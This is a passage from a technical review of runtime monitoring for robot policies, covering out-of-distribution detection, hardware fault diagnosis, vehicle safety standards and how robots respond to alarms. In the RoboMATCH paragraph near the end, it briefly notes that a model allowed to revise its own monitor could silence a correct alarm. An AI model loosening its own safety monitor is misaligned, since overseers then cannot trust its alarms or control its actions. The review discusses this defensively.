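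The proof leaves room for detectors that work under narrower assumptions. For fully connected networks and distributions that don't overlap, Fang's group found that detection is learnable exactly when the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are too many possible images for the result to be useful in practice. The theory also allows detection in a more useful case, when unknown images differ clearly from ordinary ones in content and style. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) likewise finds that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

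Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identified an assumption that suits distance monitors particularly well: every unknown input lies more than a known distance τ from all ordinary inputs. Detection is learnable under this assumption. Their procedure accepts only inputs that could not be unknown, given the training examples. Here, those are the inputs within τ of a training example, so the procedure is a nearest-neighbour monitor with threshold τ. It never accepts an unknown input, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as the training set grows.

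Coverage can grow impractically slowly as training examples are added. If ordinary inputs fill a 20-dimensional cube with sides of 10τ, it takes at least 5²⁰ training examples, or about 95 trillion, to put every point in the cube within τ of one. Real features usually vary less freely, but 50 demonstrations may still leave large gaps, and ordinary inputs in those gaps will raise false alarms.

For a robot with a known task, the theorem rules out a guarantee that the monitor will detect everything unfamiliar, but an engineer can still check whether the drinking glass, a child's hand and an open drawer all lie more than τ from the demonstrations. The distance has to be measured in the features that the monitor uses, and feature collapse can put any of them within τ even when the images look completely different.

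### Whether distance answers the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that a feature-based method determines only whether an input's features lie far from the training features, whereas an OOD detector should determine whether the input comes from a different distribution. They argue that no better formula can fix this for a supervised model that has seen only ordinary data, because its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes ordinary inputs from unknown ones.

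In their simplest demonstration, they trained a ResNet-18 to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', another case of feature collapse, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

In their larger tests, Li and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. To measure how much information the features lack, they trained a linear classifier to tell ordinary features from OOD ones. On a difficult set of new objects, the classifier's AUROC fell more than 0.05 short of 1, even with features from a very large DINOv2 model. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

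The other source is variation unrelated to the unknown inputs. When the team chose the principal components that worked best for a particular OOD set, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 components that suited one set of new objects made detection worse on photographs of textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

Adding examples of unknown inputs to the training data has similar limits. Li's group trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as something else, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like the porcupines and keyboards. When they trained a network to be uncertain about a large collection of outliers, its accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions fell by more than 10%. For a robot that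 has to work in different light, that loss would outweigh the benefit.

The objection is strongest against a monitor that uses only a policy's own features and is supposed to recognise anything new. It is weaker for a robot with a known task, because the engineer can record some of the hazards and choose features that respond to them, although this may make the monitor less sensitive to others. The robot's owner also mainly needs warning of failure, which even a perfect out-of-distribution detector doesn't provide.

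### Testing performance instead of novelty

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) deals with harmless novelty by defining new conditions as out of distribution only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than under the training distribution. Each attempt has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failure.

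They first train the policy with PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that bounds how well a trained model will perform on new cases of the same kind. This gives an upper limit B on the expected cost in training conditions, which holds with probability 1 − δ. The robot then makes n attempts in the new conditions, with average cost m. The test declares a harmful shift if

m − √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n) > B.

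The square root allows for bad luck in a small number of attempts. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′. A matching test uses a lower limit on the training cost to check whether conditions are no worse than in training, and the probability of wrongly concluding this has its own bound. If neither test succeeds, the result is "unknown".

For a robot arm that learned to grasp mugs, B was 0.1 with δ = 0.01. Setting δ′ = 0.04 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. With 10 attempts, the allowance for luck is 0.40, so the arm must fail at least 6 times to trigger the alarm. With 100 attempts, the allowance is 0.13, and 23 failures trigger it. When the team replaced the mugs with bowls, the test detected the shift after four grasps in simulation and three on the real arm.

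Farid's group also simulated a drone avoiding obstacles in an arrangement that was new but no harder than those in training. Two detectors based on the policy's output scores flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the task-driven test flagged 0.1%. On a real drone, the task-driven test detected the shift caused by strong wind from a fan, even though the policy's depth images could not show the wind. The test doesn't identify the cause of a shift.

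However, the robot has to perform badly before the test can detect a shift. This is acceptable when an arm drops plastic mugs, but not when a drone flies near people. Small deteriorations also take a long time to detect. If the arm's failure rate rises to 15%, with B still at 0.1, the test needs about 640 attempts, assuming the observed failure rate is also 15%. In the drone experiment, ten flights through narrower gaps weren't enough to declare a shift. The guarantee also assumes independent attempts in a fixed batch, so checking after every attempt and stopping at the first positive result would require a sequential version of the test.

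A distance monitor and a performance test therefore work well together, because the monitor can warn of a shift from the first image and the test can later show whether the new conditions reduce performance. For a finished policy, an engineer could replace the PAC-Bayes bound with one calculated from held-out trials.

### Recognising a shift, then predicting failure

Zhu and colleagues designed VLA-Scope to predict failure while there is still time to act, and to detect distribution shift separately. Before the arm moves, one classifier labels the first image and instruction as in or out of distribution, and another assigns the input to one of seven kinds of change. If the first classifier detects a shift, a third model estimates the risk of failure at every step from the tenth onwards.

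The risk model is a logistic regression with 53 inputs. Seven encode the kind of change, and 14 summarise the commands so far, including the size and variability of the movements and how often the gripper switches between opening and closing. The other 32 are a compressed average of the policy's internal features since step 10. The team trained the model on the final outcomes of earlier rollouts.

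Evidence from the robot's behaviour improves failure prediction considerably, with an AUROC of 0.69 after 10 actions, 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60. The kind of change alone is a much weaker predictor, with an AUROC of 0.67 at step 60. It is still somewhat informative, because altered camera views led to failure in 77.5% of rollouts and altered object layouts in only 27.5%. A nearest-neighbour distance on the initial features detected altered inputs with an AUROC of 0.82, but it can't distinguish between these two kinds of change.

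The first stage can keep a rollout from reaching the second. It let 216 of the 1,400 altered rollouts pass as ordinary, and 45 of those failed without receiving a risk score. It also runs only once, so it can't detect a person who walks into view halfway through the task or a shift caused by the robot's own errors. The team held out whole tasks for testing but used the same seven categories of change in training and testing, so the results don't show how the system would handle a new kind.

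The risk model also raises false alarms. By step 60, its risk estimate had crossed 50% at least once in 84% of the rollouts that later failed, but also in 51% of those that succeeded. Counting only rollouts whose estimate was above 50% at step 60 itself reduced these figures to 71% and 13%. Running the risk model on every rollout, with the shift category only as an extra input, would remove the blind spot at the first stage. Zhu's group tested the risk model only on altered rollouts, so this version would need ordinary rollouts in its training data, and its false alarms would have to be measured again.

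## Telling a changed environment from failing hardware

A large feature distance can come from a new kitchen or from grease on the camera lens. A new kitchen may call for more demonstrations and a greasy lens for cleaning, but the distance is a single number and can't be used to tell them apart. Poor task results aren't enough to identify the cause either. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp may be unsuitable, or the motion may come too late, and only evidence from the relevant components can show which. Hardware-health monitoring provides some of that evidence.

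### What hardware-health monitoring measures

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, groups sensors, actuators, power supply and low-level communication into one layer, the robot's physical interface with its surroundings. Most measurements of this layer's health are single numbers with physical units, so a technician can interpret them more easily than a feature vector.

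| Measurement | What it can reveal | A simple check |
|---|---|---|
| Motor current | friction, a worn gearbox, a jam | compare with the current that the motion should need |
| Motor temperature | overload, blocked cooling | compare with the rated limit and with recent current |
| Joint angles from encoders | a slipped encoder, a loose coupling | compare the encoder on the motor with the one on the joint |
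| Arrival times of images | dropped or late frames, a stalled driver | measure the time since the last new frame |
| Lens clarity | dirt, condensation, scratches | look for blurred patches that stay put when the camera moves |
| Calibration | a camera that heat, vibration or a knock has shifted | view a marker whose position is known |
| Rotation rate from a gyroscope | a constant or slowly growing bias | read it while the robot stands still |

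### Predict a reading, subtract and test

Many of these checks compute a residual, r = y − ŷ, the difference between a reading y and a prediction ŷ. The prediction can come from physics, another sensor or a function fitted to data from healthy hardware. While the hardware is healthy and the prediction is good, residuals scatter around zero with a standard deviation σ, which the engineer measures in normal operation. The monitor raises an alarm when |r|/σ exceeds a threshold.

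For the kitchen arm's elbow motor, the link masses and the planned motion determine the torque, which determines the current. Suppose the model predicts 2.0 amperes and σ is 0.1. A reading of 2.6 gives a residual of 0.6, or six standard deviations. A fixed limit of 4 amperes, set high enough to allow fast movements, would not flag this reading.

The residual depends on the model as well as the motor. If the model assumes an empty mug, lifting a full one takes more current than predicted, which also raises the residual. The engineer can repeat the motion with nothing in the gripper. If the residual remains, the arm probably needs maintenance.

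Several residuals together can locate a fault. An engineer can get the elbow's angle from the motor encoder (after allowing for the gearbox), the joint encoder or a camera that views the arm. If the joint encoder slips by 5 degrees, it disagrees with the other two, which still agree with each other. With only the joint encoder and one other measurement, the engineer would see the disagreement but not know which reading was wrong.

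Detecting a small, steady error requires averaging many readings. Suppose a gyroscope on a motionless robot has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 radians per second and a bias of 0.02. A single reading can't reveal the bias, but the average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.005, so the bias is four standard deviations from zero. A cumulative sum can detect a bias that develops slowly.

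Feature distance also compares an observation with normal data, but it doesn't predict what the camera should show at a given moment. If the camera freezes on an ordinary view of the worktop, the distance stays small. A residual test that accounts for the arm's motion would predict a change in the view.

### Faults and limits in the vehicle safety standards

Carmakers use separate standards for broken parts and for systems that work as designed but not well enough, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) explains. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a part fail, an error as a discrepancy between a measured value and the correct one, and a failure as the end of the intended behaviour. In the kitchen, a loose encoder is a fault, a reading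 that is 5 degrees off is an error, and an arm that stops following its commands is a failure.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from a system's limits rather than from a fault. A camera in thick fog may work perfectly and still show nothing useful. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) describes a mobile robot that its makers have validated for the lighting, floor and traffic of a mapped warehouse aisle, but not for a loading dock. The robot could fail at the dock with all its parts working. Similarly, a neural network's code can run correctly and still give a wrong answer on an unfamiliar image. Health checks mostly address faults, while feature distance mostly addresses the limits that ISO 21448 covers, though dirt or damage that alters the image can also raise the distance.

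The boundary between a changed environment and failing hardware is not always clear. Possenti's group sort faults in cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) into hardware, calibration, software, environmental and combined faults. They assign the first three to ISO 26262 and environmental faults to ISO 21448. Dirt on a sensor's window counts as environmental, although it requires maintenance, as a broken part would. Heat can fall into two categories because it can deform a sensor's housing or make its calibration drift.

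Combined faults are even harder to tell from a changed environment. A crack in a lens can let moisture in, and the condensation scatters light in a pattern that keeps changing. Possenti and colleagues warn that such symptoms can resemble ordinary variation in a scene and fail to trigger a monitor's thresholds. They inferred these combinations from single faults rather than from records of real failures, so it is unclear how common the combinations are.

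### The four combinations of distance and health

An engineer can use the two signals together to decide what to check first.

| Feature distance | Hardware health | Example | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Good | the arm clears mugs from its usual worktop | ordinary operation, or a failure that looks familiar | check that the task is progressing |
| High | Good | a robot with healthy sensors enters a new building | a changed environment | find out in supervised attempts whether the policy copes |
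| Normal | Bad | the images look ordinary but the gyroscope has a bias | a fault that the images don't show | compare the suspect sensor with another one |
| High | Bad | grease covers part of the lens | a fault that alters the images, perhaps along with a new scene | repair the hardware, then measure the distance again |

In the last row, if the distance falls to its usual range after someone cleans the lens, the grease explains the alarm. If it stays high, the surroundings have probably changed too. "Good" means only that the readings passed the available checks, so a robot without a second encoder could appear in the second row even if its encoder has slipped.

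Hardware health checks can't replace feature-space distance as a sign of distribution shift. When a robot enters a new building, its motors still draw the expected current, its encoders agree and its frames arrive on time. Every residual stays near zero, even though the building may have glass doors that were absent from the policy's training data.

Feature-space distance can't replace hardware health checks. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) added a bias of 0.3 radians per second (about 17 degrees per second) to the gyroscope of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot failed to walk properly in all 16 attempts. The bias doesn't directly affect camera images, so a distance computed from a camera on the robot could be normal at first. It might rise once the robot veered off course, but by then the fault would already have affected the robot's behaviour.

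Timing faults can be just as hard to detect from images. Possenti's group released a toolkit that injects 94 types of fault into recorded sensor data. In one, the camera keeps repeating its last good frame, and in another, frames arrive up to 0.8 seconds late. In both cases, each frame is a real picture of a familiar scene but is out of date.

Software status reports can also miss a problem. *DeepInsight II* (2026) describes a real robot that failed at the handoff between two software modules, although both reported success. The robot's estimate of its position had drifted by 0.10 to 0.20 metres, at least half of the 0.20-metre margin that the next step relied on. This happened in one of eight attempts, but it shows why a health monitor should check physical quantities as well as whether each program finished.

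### An early attempt to find the cause

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tried to identify the cause of a shift without hardware readings. It ran Luo's recency test separately on the system's inputs and outputs. In this test, a classifier guesses which of two samples is newer.

The main example was again a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. The inputs are images, and the outputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A degraded camera makes the images grainier, but the aircraft should still follow the same kind of path, so only the inputs should change. A new airport looks different and has a runway of a different width, so both the inputs and the outputs should change.

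The team ran 100 trials in which they added random noise to the images and 100 in which they switched to images from another airport. They compared their method with an older method that used nearest-neighbour distance for one test and a related ratio score for the other. The table gives the average number of samples before the correct alarm.

| Change | Test that identifies it | Learned classifier | Older method |
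|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera | inputs | 14.9 | 38.1 |
| New airport | outputs | 21.7 | 62.8 |

Neither method raised a false alarm when nothing had changed. The earliest possible alarm comes at the thirteenth sample, as in Luo's test, so 14.9 samples is nearly as fast as the method allows. On a real floating robot like Luo's, the classifier took 23.5 samples to detect a noisy camera and 18.2 to detect a new starting position. Nearest-neighbour distance took 31.9 and 58.3 samples, respectively.

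Choosing the right repair made a large difference. Before the change, the mean squared error of the aircraft's position and heading estimates was 0.17. The table shows the error after each repair.

| Repair | Noisy camera | New airport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Retrain, all data weighted equally | 0.549 | 0.430 |
| Retrain, recent data weighted more | 0.428 | 0.225 |
| Replace the camera | 0.175 | 0.759 |

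A new camera almost completely fixed the errors caused by camera noise but did almost nothing for those caused by the changed environment. Retraining helped somewhat with the noisy camera, but the error was still 2.5 times the original. An engineer who retrains after every alarm could therefore see some improvement and never discover that the camera was failing.

Hindy and colleagues also compared targeted repairs with scheduled maintenance, which applied every repair at fixed intervals. The monitored aircraft never crashed, while the aircraft on fixed schedules crashed between 3.5 and 5.6 times on average over a simulated lifetime of 1,000 iterations, because a change soon after one service could cause a crash before the next. Maintenance at twice the average rate of change gave a lower average error than monitoring (0.248 compared with 0.281), but the aircraft still crashed 3.8 times on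 average.

A bad sensor can also change the network's outputs, for example by making it misjudge the aircraft's position in noisy images. The method's weakness is that it assumes this doesn't happen. In a later experiment, camera noise set off the input test after 15.5 samples on average and the output test after 26.2. The new airport set off the output test after 16.4 and the input test after 22.7. Since both tests raise an alarm in both cases, the diagnosis depends on which alarm comes first. The order was correct in every trial, but milder noise or a more similar airport might reverse it.

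A change in the inputs alone does not imply a hardware fault either. Hindy's group made the images brighter or darker and added a third test, based on features that respond strongly to brightness. This test raised the first alarm in 89% of trials, and the test for sensor degradation raised it in the rest. Without the third test, the sensor test would usually have raised the first alarm, after 23.0 samples compared with 28.8 for the output test. An engineer who acted on its alarm would have replaced a working camera because the light had changed. A direct hardware check could prevent this mistake. For example, a picture taken with the lens covered shows whether graininess comes from the camera.

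### Locating a faulty sensor on a walking robot

When a sensor fails on a moving robot, the healthy sensors may also give unusual readings. For example, if a biased thigh encoder makes a four-legged robot drift sideways, the drift also changes the readings from the gyroscope and the other joints, and the timing of each footfall, so the sensor with the strangest reading may be working correctly.

Ziegler and colleagues deal with this by estimating how much each sensor contributes to the robot's abnormal movements. They fit a simple model to a walking policy's behaviour, using only the policy's inputs and its commands to the 12 joints. The model never controls the robot. It represents each command as a regular gait plus a correction, and the correction as a sum of contributions from 57 inputs. The weight of each input varies over the stride, because the same foot-contact reading means something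 different when the foot should be in the air.

The team then recorded healthy walking and divided the stride into 20 phases. For each phase, they computed the average correction at each joint, its standard deviation and the average contribution of each input. To diagnose a fault, the method selects every correction more than two standard deviations from its average for that phase. A sensor's score rises when its contribution pushes the correction in the abnormal direction and falls when it pushes the other way.

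For example, suppose a knee correction is normally 0.02 in some phase, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and is now 0.10, which is four standard deviations above normal. If the gyroscope's contribution has risen from 0.01 to 0.07, its score is 0.06. If an encoder's contribution has risen by 0.03 and a foot sensor's has fallen by 0.01, their scores are 0.03 and −0.01. The three scores add up to 0.08, the full increase in the correction. Adding each sensor's scores over many joints and moments gives a ranking of the sensors.

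The method corrects only the suspect reading before it reaches the policy. If the sensor normally varies a lot over a stride, the method replaces the reading with the sensor's healthy average for the current phase. Otherwise, it estimates the sensor's bias and subtracts it. Foot-contact sensors instead get constant normal values. In one case, a thigh encoder was off by 0.3 radians, and correcting it increased successful walks from 3 of 16 to all 16.

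The team injected 37 faults, including offsets, stuck readings, drift and dropouts. They tested repairs on 20 of them, running each from 16 random starts both with and without a sideways push, for a total of 640 episodes per method. For the results in the table, each method diagnosed the fault from earlier recordings and repaired it in new episodes.

| Method for choosing the sensor | Faults located, of 37 | Episodes with successful walking, of 640 |
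|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 |
| Deviation from healthy readings | 8 | 248 |
| Boosted decision trees in place of the simple model | 5 | 277 |
| Structured model | 27 | 429 |
| Gradients from inside the policy | 33 | 408 |
| Correct sensor known in advance | 37 | 451 |

Deviation from healthy readings is the closest of these methods to a distance monitor, because it scores each sensor by how far its readings are from normal ones at the same phase. It found 8 faults, and repairs based on its choices did slightly worse than no repair. The decision trees predicted the policy's normal actions as accurately as the structured model did, so a model that imitates a policy well may not be good at diagnosing the policy's sensors.

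A robot in use has to detect, diagnose and repair the fault within one episode. In this harder test, the structured model increased successful walks from 259 to 382 of 640. It raised an alarm in 454 episodes, nearly always after about 5.5 seconds, the earliest the method allows a decision. This wait probably explains part of the gap between 382 and 429. There were no false alarms in 64 healthy episodes, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. A simple detector that counted unusual readings never raised an alarm, but the team tried only one threshold.

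The choice of faults probably makes the method look better than it is. Ziegler's group chose 10 of the 22 main faults partly because an early version diagnosed them well. On the nine of these that they repaired, using earlier recordings for diagnosis, the share of episodes in which the robot walked rose from 32% to 76%. On the other eleven, it rose from 47% to 60%, a smaller but still real improvement. All the tests were in simulation, with one policy and a separately fitted model for each type of robot. On two other four-legged robots, the structured model again helped, but gradients from inside the policy worked better.

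The monitor can also get the phase of a stride wrong if the contact sensor on the front left foot is faulty, because it starts its clock for each stride when that foot touches the ground. For three such faults, 76 of 96 episodes succeeded without repair and 71 with repair.

### Diagnosing a whole perception system

A self-driving car has many perception modules, and a fault in one can spread to others that use its output. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) was among the first papers to treat fault diagnosis as a problem for the whole system. Its method represents the modules, their outputs and the consistency tests between them as a graph. It checks whether each module's output is plausible and agrees with the others, and doesn't require knowing how the module works.

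In the simplest version, an algorithm looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the test results. Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar that each detect obstacles, and tests compare every pair. If the lidar and radar agree with each other but not with the camera, a faulty camera alone explains the results. If the car has only a camera and a lidar, a disagreement shows that there is a fault but not which sensor has it. Antonante and colleagues derive limits of this kind on how many faults a given system can identify.

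The smallest explanation can be wrong when one cause affects several sensors. In fog, the camera and the lidar might both miss a parked car that the radar detects. Because the camera and lidar outputs match, the smallest explanation is a faulty radar, even though the radar is the only sensor working well. The team's other versions, which use probabilities or a trained neural network, could in principle learn that fog affects cameras and lidars together. A high feature distance for the camera image would also be useful evidence, and the framework could include it, because it already counts an out-of-distribution input as one way a module can fail.

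Antonante's group tested the approach in a simulator on Apollo, an open-source driving system. Some of their algorithms were more accurate than common baselines, and in realistic scenarios the warnings left enough time to stop before an accident. Diagnosis typically took less than 5 milliseconds.

Later work reduces the need for spare sensors. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, predict what a set of tests would show under each possible fault, then update the probability of each fault as results arrive. Their simulated spacecraft uses one camera to navigate near an asteroid. The camera may be damaged, or its view may move too fast or contain too little detail. Six measurements, including image sharpness and the number of recognisable points, help tell these problems apart.

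The spacecraft can also turn to make the causes easier to distinguish. Suppose camera damage and poor visibility start out equally likely, and the first result is twice as likely if the camera is damaged. The probability of damage then rises to 67%. If the spacecraft turns to a view where the next result is twelve times as likely with a damaged camera, the probability rises to 96%. Han and colleagues choose turns that should give such clear results, with a penalty for straying from the planned path.

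All the methods compared identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. For mild faults, only the method that chose its turns succeeded in every case, and random turns did worse. The experiments assume that only one fault occurs at a time, so they don't cover a dirty lens in a new building. A kitchen robot can still apply the principle easily by moving its wrist camera a few centimetres. A stain on the worktop will shift in the image, while a smear on the lens will stay in the same place.

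### Cameras and lidars that degrade

A monitor trained to recognise particular image defects can warn earlier than a general distance. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network on driving images with 12 artificial degradations, including fog, motion blur, sensor noise and an obstructed lens. The network estimates the severity sᵢ of each degradation from 0 to 1, and a health score combines them:

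H = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^w₁₂.

The weight w is larger for more dangerous defects. At a severity of 0.3, an obstructed lens (w = 1.84) reduces the score to 0.52, which counts as critical, while image compression (w = 0.76) reduces it only to 0.76. Because the scores are multiplied rather than averaged, mild defects can't offset a severe one.

Aher compared this score with a feature distance from clean images. As each degradation worsened, the health score gave a warning 0.47 severity units before an object detector lost 20% of its accuracy, and the distance gave one 0.19 units before. The health score had an advantage because its training included the same 12 degradations as the test, while the distance was based only on clean images. The health score also fell below the warning level for all 12 degradations, although five never caused the 20% loss. On real photographs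 of fog, rain and snow, the network identified the weather with a balanced accuracy of 84%.

Monitors built for specific defects can miss others. In *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) built a simple monitor for surveillance cameras that detects covered lenses and sudden changes in brightness. It caught 67% of the tampering it was designed to detect and 1.6% of other kinds, with no false alarms in about nine hours of video. Feature-space distance is useful alongside such a monitor because it may respond to defects that nobody listed.

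Sometimes identifying the reliable sensor matters more than deciding whether the problem counts as a fault. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a ground robot in real tunnels filled with smoke. The lidar's measurements were misleading although the sensor was healthy, so the problem falls under ISO 21448. The robot's monitor summarises each scan in 12 numbers, including the number and density of returned points, the age of the scan and the disagreement between positions estimated from lidar and radar. If a network trained to reconstruct healthy sequences of these numbers has a high reconstruction error, the robot takes its position from radar.

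A second rule makes the same switch if no new scan arrives for 1.5 seconds. The robot needed both rules because the lidar kept sending increasingly poor scans on one route but stopped sending them on the other, which left the network with nothing new to score. The first rule may be slow to react, because the network uses 100 scans, or about 20 seconds of data, and the monitor also averages the last 50 scores. The tunnels had no independent record of the robot's position, and Mukherjee and colleagues used the radar estimate as the reference in smoke. A system that switches to radar will agree with that reference, so the experiment shows that switching worked but not how accurate the resulting positions were.

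When several problems occur together, fixing the most visible one may not help. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) estimate how much the risk of failure would fall if each problem were removed. Their model learns one representation of the scene and another with a separate block for each known problem, such as fog, blur, poor light or an added object. Setting a block to zero simulates removing that problem, and the change in predicted risk shows how much the problem contributes. If the risk is 0.8 with poor light and an extra bowl, 0.2 without the poor light and 0.75 without the bowl, the owner should turn on a lamp before moving the bowl.

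For OpenVLA with several problems at once, the estimates were off by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.24 to 0.31 for three general vision-language models. Features from a general image encoder gave slightly better estimates than the policy's own features, which had an average error of 0.12. In one demonstration on a real arm, the model assigned little risk to an extra object and a lot to near-darkness, and the arm succeeded after someone restored the light. The method requires labelled examples of every problem it should recognise. It also uses only the image and the instruction, so a biased gyroscope or a worn gearbox would still need its own check.

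## Responding to an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the robot can act on it in time. Suppose a wheeled robot drives at 1.5 metres a second, its camera takes 10 frames a second, and its monitor waits for five alarms in a row before braking at 2 metres per second squared. The fifth frame arrives up to 0.5 seconds after a hazard comes into view, and by then the robot has moved 0.75 metres. Braking takes another 0.56 metres, so the robot stops after about 1.3 metres. In general,

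stopping distance = v(n/f + c) + v²/(2b),

where v is the speed, n the number of alarms required, f the frame rate, c the computing delay and b the deceleration. In the rows on averaging, ordinary frames score 3 and the hazard raises the score to 7.

| Monitor | Delay before braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Five alarms in a row | 0.5 s | 1.31 m |
| One alarm | 0.1 s | 0.71 m |
| Five alarms, plus 0.2 s of computing | 0.7 s | 1.61 m |
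| Five alarms, 0.54 s of computing per image | at least 2.7 s | at least 4.6 m |
| Average of ten frames, threshold 6 | 0.8 s | 1.76 m |
| Average of ten frames, threshold 5 | 0.6 s | 1.46 m |

The distance in the fourth row is the longest because a detector slower than the camera has to skip frames, so the robot must wait for five results, which takes longer than five frames. Lowering the threshold on the averaged score shortens the distance by 0.3 metres but causes more false alarms. Halving the robot's speed reduces the distance in the first row to 0.52 metres.

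The robot can also start braking at the first alarm and release the brakes if the next frame looks normal. If the hazard is real, it stops within 0.71 metres, and a single false alarm only slows it briefly from 1.5 to 1.3 metres a second. The main argument for graded responses is that a mild, reversible response can begin on much weaker evidence than a full stop.

### The Duckietown braking study

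An early test on a real robot shows how much computing delay matters. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) drove a small robot along a miniature road towards an obstacle 70 centimetres away. The robot's detector, a variational autoencoder, compressed each image and measured the result's distance from the distribution expected of ordinary images. The wheels were set to stop after a single score above the threshold.

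The robot stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs, at a median of 14.5 centimetres from the obstacle. Before each of the five collisions, the camera took an image that scored above the threshold, but the detector returned the result too late. The detector took a median of 0.54 seconds per image (the paper prints 542 seconds, an obvious error), and the last two results before each collision both took longer than that, up to 1.3 seconds. If the times were independent, the chance of this happening in all five cases would be about one in a thousand.

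The team used the recorded scores to estimate what other thresholds would have done. Lower thresholds would have stopped the robot farther from the obstacle and prevented some collisions, but they would also have stopped it while the obstacle was still too far away to matter. Even the original threshold was exceeded by 20% of ordinary images. If images were independent, the robot would have only an 11% chance of getting past ten ordinary ones without stopping. Every run had an obstacle, so the study didn't measure how often the robot would stop on an empty road.

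A year later, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Demo Abstract*, used a faster computer and a different detector to stop a similar robot in confetti that simulated snow. A detector of this kind took about 53 milliseconds per result when it ran alone. With lane following and object detection running on the same processor, the team could guarantee a response only within 800 milliseconds. At 1.5 metres a second, a robot would travel 1.2 metres in that time. Engineers should therefore measure the delay with all the robot's other programs running.

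### Which response is safe

| Response | Safe when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | the robot is stable at low speed | the policy still makes the same mistake, only more slowly |
| Stop | the robot can rest where it is and holds nothing dangerous | a fall, a spill or a blocked exit |
| Switch to a simpler controller | the controller doesn't rely on the input that caused the alarm | the same bad image misleads both |
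| Ask a person | the robot can wait safely for an answer | the person answers late or lacks information |
| Continue and log | mistakes are cheap and reversible, and force and collision limits stay active | the alarm was right |

Stopping a robot after an alarm can cause an accident, even though it seems cautious. A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. A drone can't stop its motors in the air, and hovering drains the battery it needs for landing. A kitchen arm that halts while holding a pan of hot oil may leave the pan above somebody's hand.

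Braking can also tip over a wheeled robot with a tall load. If the centre of mass is 1 metre above the floor and 15 centimetres behind the front wheels, the robot tips at a deceleration of about 1.5 metres per second squared, less than the 2 assumed above. Braking at 1.4 instead lengthens the total stopping distance from 1.3 to about 1.55 metres.

The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends choosing a minimum-risk condition for each robot and task, which may mean retreating, setting down a load or holding it steady. Reaching that condition also takes planning since, as Gao and colleagues note, an arm can put down a mug only if a suitable surface is within reach.

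A simpler controller is not always safer. Duckietown's lane follower uses conventional image processing instead of a neural network, but Yuhas and Easwaran point out that it would mistake stray lines for road markings in heavy snow. A fallback that uses wheel sensors or a laser scanner would be less likely to fail when the camera does.

People respond too slowly to prevent most collisions and falls. If an operator takes 10 seconds to answer an alarm, a robot that keeps driving at 1.5 metres a second travels 15 metres in that time. The operator also needs to know what the robot was doing, what set off the alarm, which actions are available and how much time is left.

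A robot that responds to an alarm with "continue and log" can still change how it operates. In *RoboMATCH* (2026), an anomaly interrupts a long batch of actions, and the robot can continue in short batches while a model reviews the logged checks after each one. If the model classifies the alarm as false, it can revise the monitor and return to long batches. However, a model that can loosen its own monitor could also silence a correct alarm, so force and collision limits should be outside its control.

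### When acting costs more than it saves

A response can do more harm than good even if the monitor predicts failure well. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the full state of a simulated robot at many points in its rollouts, then restored each state and tried different responses from it. Of 66 failed rollouts by OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, only 14 contained a point from which continuing would probably have succeeded. Adding a scripted response, in which the arm pauses, releases any object and backs away, raised the number of rollouts with a point of likely recovery to 34. In some other conditions, the script made success less likely.

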